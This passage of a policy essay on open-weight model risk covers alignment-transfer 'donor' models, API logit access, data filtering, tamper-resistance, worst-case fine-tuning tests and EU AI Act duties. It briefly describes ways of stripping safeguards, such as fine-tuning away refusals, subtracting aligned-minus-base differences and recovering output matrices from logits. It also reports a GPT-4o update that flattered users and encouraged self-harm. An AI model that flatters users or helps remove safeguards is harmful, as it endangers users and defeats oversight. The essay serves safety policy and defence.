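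A developer can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be harmful. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it reversed an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and encourage self-harm. As *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out, the company can't do this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues consider filters and other external safeguards valuable to publish with a model, but trivial for a downloader to disable. A donor is also valuable to publish with a model, and just as trivial to disable.

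How much this matters depends on who runs the model. For example, a hospital might run a medical model on its own servers to keep patient data on site, and training on clinical text might have unintentionally weakened the model's refusals. The hospital would want to restore them and would control the software, so a transfer method could suit it well. AlignBeam's results with a medical recipient suggest that even a general donor could help. The hospital would still have to check that the combined system answers legitimate questions about overdoses and drug interactions. It would also need an alarm in case a software update dropped the donor, because the model would keep answering just as fluently without it.

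A company that hosts hundreds of community models did not train them and cannot examine each one closely. Many of them will be fine-tuned versions of a few base models, so a single donor could guide every model that shares its vocabulary. The host could turn the donor on by default and test it with a sample of those models. But some customers will have chosen a model because it refuses less, and they may move to another host.

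The host has this control only over models it runs itself. A site that distributes files can choose which files to offer and to whom, but it cannot control how people use them after downloading. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes distribution platforms and downstream operators as the main remaining points of control.

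Someone who wants no safeguards can run the recipient alone or, if it refuses, look for a version that doesn't. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Lack of skill is only a weak barrier because, as Tse and colleagues note, one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Cost is more of an obstacle for the largest models, which take substantial computing power even to run.

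### Should developers publish base and aligned versions together?

Many developers already release both the base version of a model and the version trained for alignment. Meta did this with Llama 2 and Llama 3, Google with Gemma 2, and the Allen Institute for AI with OLMo. Anyone who has both versions can calculate the difference between them, either in their weights or in their next-token scores. Proxy-tuning depends on this difference. If adding the difference makes refusals more likely, subtracting it should make them less likely.

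Research is one reason to publish both the base and chat versions of a model. Qi and colleagues needed both versions of Llama 2 and Gemma to find that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to learn this another way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

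Publishing the base version also helps competitors, who can apply their own post-training instead of accepting the original developer's choices. An industry letter of July 2026 made the broader argument that downloadable models widen access and give users more control. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* reports that more than 270 organisations had signed it by early August, according to Microsoft.

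Releasing a base model alongside its aligned version probably makes safety only slightly easier to remove, because someone with just the aligned version could still fine-tune it to stop refusing, which is inexpensive. Withholding the base version would hinder well-meaning users more than people trying to remove the safeguards, since proxy-tuning requires it. Well-meaning users could still make safety vectors as Bhardwaj and colleagues did, from a chat model and a harmful copy of it.

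A better argument for caution is that abilities can transfer along with alignment. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, the best small reasoning model raised a larger base model's mathematics score almost to that of a directly trained version. Suppose a developer publishes a large base model but withholds the tuned version because it is more capable. If small tuned models from the same family are public, outsiders may be able to recover much of the withheld version's extra ability without training anything.

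### What does an API give away when it returns full logits?

A developer can also keep the weights private and let customers query the model through an API. The transfer methods a customer can use then depend on what the API returns.

| What the API provides | What a customer can do with small models |
|---|---|
| Complete answers only | Choose the best of several answers |
| Continuations of a text the customer supplies | Write the opening of an answer, or use weak-to-strong search |
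| Continuations, with the probability of the top token | Use nudging |
| Scores for the whole vocabulary at every step | Use proxy-tuning, if the vocabularies match |

Log-probabilities work as well as logits for proxy-tuning. At each step the two differ only by a constant, which disappears when the probabilities are normalized. An API that returns only the five most likely tokens is much less useful. If a model rarely refuses, "Sorry" may not be among the five, so the offset can't raise it. The same limit hinders someone trying to weaken a model that nearly always refuses.

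A customer who receives full scores from a private model can use small public models on their own computer to push it towards or away from refusals. The provider still has defences that the publisher of open weights lacks. Each call includes the answer so far, so the provider can scan the text as it grows. It can also notice a customer who makes a separate call for every token, and cut off that customer's access.

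Full logits also reveal part of the model's structure. In a standard model they equal

s = U h,

where h is the final activation and U is the matrix of output vectors. If h contains 4,096 numbers, every set of logits lies in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions, even when the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens. Someone who collects enough sets can work out the model's width, and can recover U up to an unknown change of coordinates. This leaves the other layers hidden. Casper and colleagues discuss a related risk in models that developers split between their own server and a customer's device. Attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts of small models, but researchers don't yet know how much harder this becomes with larger ones.

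Another risk is distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate an existing one. A probability for every possible token gives the imitator more information than a single chosen token.

Auditors benefit from the same access. For example, Mei and colleagues' test for substituted models requires a probability for each token in an answer. A reasonable compromise would be to give vetted auditors and researchers the full scores, and give other customers scores for only the top few tokens.

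Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar set of stages between a closed model and an open one. The company develops AI models and sells access to an API that lets customers fine-tune models without downloading them. Fine-tuning access allows more misuse than an ordinary API does, but the provider can still monitor use, maintain safeguards and revoke access.

### Which safeguards can survive release?

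Someone who downloads a model can't extract knowledge that it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to protect models with 6.9 billion parameters by removing training text on dual-use biology, which has legitimate uses but could also help someone make a weapon. A keyword search flagged documents that contained at least two listed terms. One version of the filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Another version used a small classifier to readmit harmless documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

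The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining could resist. But they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with dangerous information in the prompt.

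OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained without the cut. Half of a large dataset may be enough for a capable model to learn the subject.

Filtering cannot replace a donor, because it limits what a model knows, while a donor changes what the model is willing to do. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering can build durable safeguards when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. Filtering and a donor could work well together, since a recipient without dangerous knowledge would do less harm if someone removed the donor.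 But a knowledgeable donor might undermine the filter. If a document in the prompt can supply the missing knowledge, the donor's predictions might too, and this needs testing.

Tamper-resistant training aims to make safeguards hard to remove by further training. Researchers who develop these methods often report that they withstand training on thousands of harmful examples. In tests by other researchers, the best have lasted only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Even a method that survived thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost tens of dollars to defeat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that it is still difficult to measure how robust these safeguards are. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes safeguards designed for open release as early-stage and technically demanding, but still urges developers to invest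 in them.

Since safeguards can fail, a developer can test before release what the model could do without them. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of more than a million dollars, and played that role using OpenAI's own training methods. Further training reduced refusals of harmful requests to almost zero while preserving the model's general abilities. They then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

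OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" risk level. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. On outside biology tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers agreed the retrained model had not reached the High level. These findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

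Thinking Machines later ran a similar test on its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Versions trained to comply with harmful requests were no more useful for dangerous biology, chemistry or cyber tasks than existing open models. The company concluded that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open release.

Such tests are still rare. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, and only the gpt-oss report described such tests. Other developers may have run tests without reporting them.

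The result of even a well-run test depends on what the developer compares the model with. Both companies asked, among other things, whether their models added to the risk from existing open models. Each release then raises the baseline for the next, and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one. OpenAI also retrained its own model but not its open competitors, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

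Tests also need to cover more than fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments that include malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues list further kinds of modification, including steering, pruning, model merging and distillation. They do not list guidance from a second model, but the results on transferred reasoning suggest that they should. A developer could test the effect of such guidance by pairing the new model with the strongest small models available in its family.

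### Who is responsible for a modified model?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. These include documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and, for the most capable models, managing systemic risks. But the Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one.

In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

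Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. The heaviest retraining in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used 300 million tokens, on models already trained on 550 billion. If each token took about the same computation, the retraining needed about 0.05% of what the original training did, or one six-hundredth of the threshold.

Adding a donor, removing one or steering a model's activations involves no training of the recipient, so the computation test would not make the operator a provider. However, that test is only an indication of whether a change is significant. Removing a very capable model's refusals without training it could arguably change its systemic risk significantly, and the guidelines leave such a case open. They also treat control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified a model, so it is unclear how they would apply to a customer who combines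 a private model's logits with those of a donor.

The computation test gives modifiers a number to check and spares hobbyists from duties designed for large developers. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold, and says its approach may change. The test's weakness is that computation is a better guide to how much a model has learned than to how its behaviour has changed. Qi and colleagues showed with GPT-3.5 Turbo that a single pass through a small, harmless dataset can weaken a model's refusals.

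An operator who isn't the provider of a model can still have duties under the Act. A company that builds someone else's model into an AI system and puts the system on the EU market may be the provider of that system, and must then meet the rules for systems. This could apply to a supplier of the hospital's medical assistant, whether or not the assistant uses a donor model. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a summary page, explains that the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement. The Commission has been able to enforce model providers' duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026.

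In the United States, the debate in 2026 has focused more on whether to restrict open-weight models than on what obligations people who modify them have. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) covered part of that debate in July, and Mozilla reports that Washington considered a ban over the summer and decided against it. In September, Hedlin argued in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that what the government should do about open weights had received surprisingly little attention. Hedlin wants the government to make developing safer open models a national priority.

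Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible for harmful modifications. Transferring alignment adds another party who could be responsible, because different organisations may develop the recipient, develop the donor and operate the combined system. The operator chooses the two models and the settings, and is often the only party able to test them together. That is a good reason to make the operator responsible for the combination, while each developer remains responsible for making accurate claims about its own model.

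### Which release norms would help?

Developers already follow some practices that would help people use transfer methods more safely. The last four rows of the table are suggestions based on the transfer experiments. They build on existing proposals, but neither Tse and colleagues nor Casper and colleagues proposed them in this form.

| Norm | Status | Who follows it, or where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
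| Publish base and aligned versions together | Common practice | Meta, Google, the Allen Institute and others |
| Test the model with its refusals removed | Practised by a few developers, and proposed more widely | OpenAI and Thinking Machines do it; Tse and colleagues propose it for frontier open-weight releases |
| Release the model in stages | Practised by some developers, and proposed more widely | Z.AI did it with GLM-5.3; Tse and colleagues and Thinking Machines recommend it |
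| Publish a companion safety classifier | Practised by several developers | Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia |
| Name compatible donors | Suggestion | Extends ordinary model documentation |
| Publish a small aligned model for each tokenizer | Suggestion, though many families already include one | Extends the practice of publishing companion models |
| Report safety with and without the donor | Suggestion | Extends the comparison of models with and without safeguards |
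| Document the combined system | Suggestion | Extends ordinary model documentation |

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first gave the model to vetted security partners for controlled testing, then widened access and opened an API. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. In a staged release like this, an operator who plans to use a donor could test it with the new model during the API stage, if the API returned enough information.

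Companion classifiers are the closest precedent for publishing a donor. Casper and colleagues give Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and NemoGuard as examples. People who download a model can ignore its classifier, but Tse and colleagues argue that the classifier can still prevent accidental misuse, deter unskilled attackers and give other developers a starting point. A donor would have the same benefits.

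A developer could easily publish a list of compatible donors, but the list would be useful only if the developer had tested each pair. Gan and colleagues found that a similar vocabulary does not predict good guidance. Each entry should therefore give the exact versions, the transfer method and the test results.

Publishing a small aligned model for each tokenizer would matter most for model families that don't have one. Proxy-tuning would also need the small model's base version. AlignBeam's results with a very small donor suggest that the smallest possible model may be a poor choice. Small models can transfer reasoning skills as well as alignment. A developer worried about this could publish a donor trained mainly to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then check which other abilities it passes on.

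If developers report results both with and without the donor, they can't present the donor's safety as the recipient's own. With AlignBeam, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly all direct harmful requests in one test, but anyone who downloads it and skips the donor gets a model that refuses few of them. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate how much more dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards, and cite evidence that the increase is greater for larger models. Developers should also report how often the model refuses harmless requests, because otherwise they could improve the headline figure by choosing a donor that refuses too much.

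An operator could publish a short version of the records an auditor would need for the combined system. The model's developer could list tested donors and recommended settings with the information it publishes to get an exemption under the EU AI Act. The Act exempts providers of open-source models without systemic risk from preparing separate documentation for companies that build on them. To qualify, according to the European Commission, they must publish the model's capabilities and limitations and the technical means needed to integrate it into other systems.

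This information could easily get lost when people modify a model and upload it again. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on a model's use often fail to carry over to the modified copies. Platforms could display the original model's recommended donors on the page of each fine-tuned version, marked as untested until someone reports results for that version.
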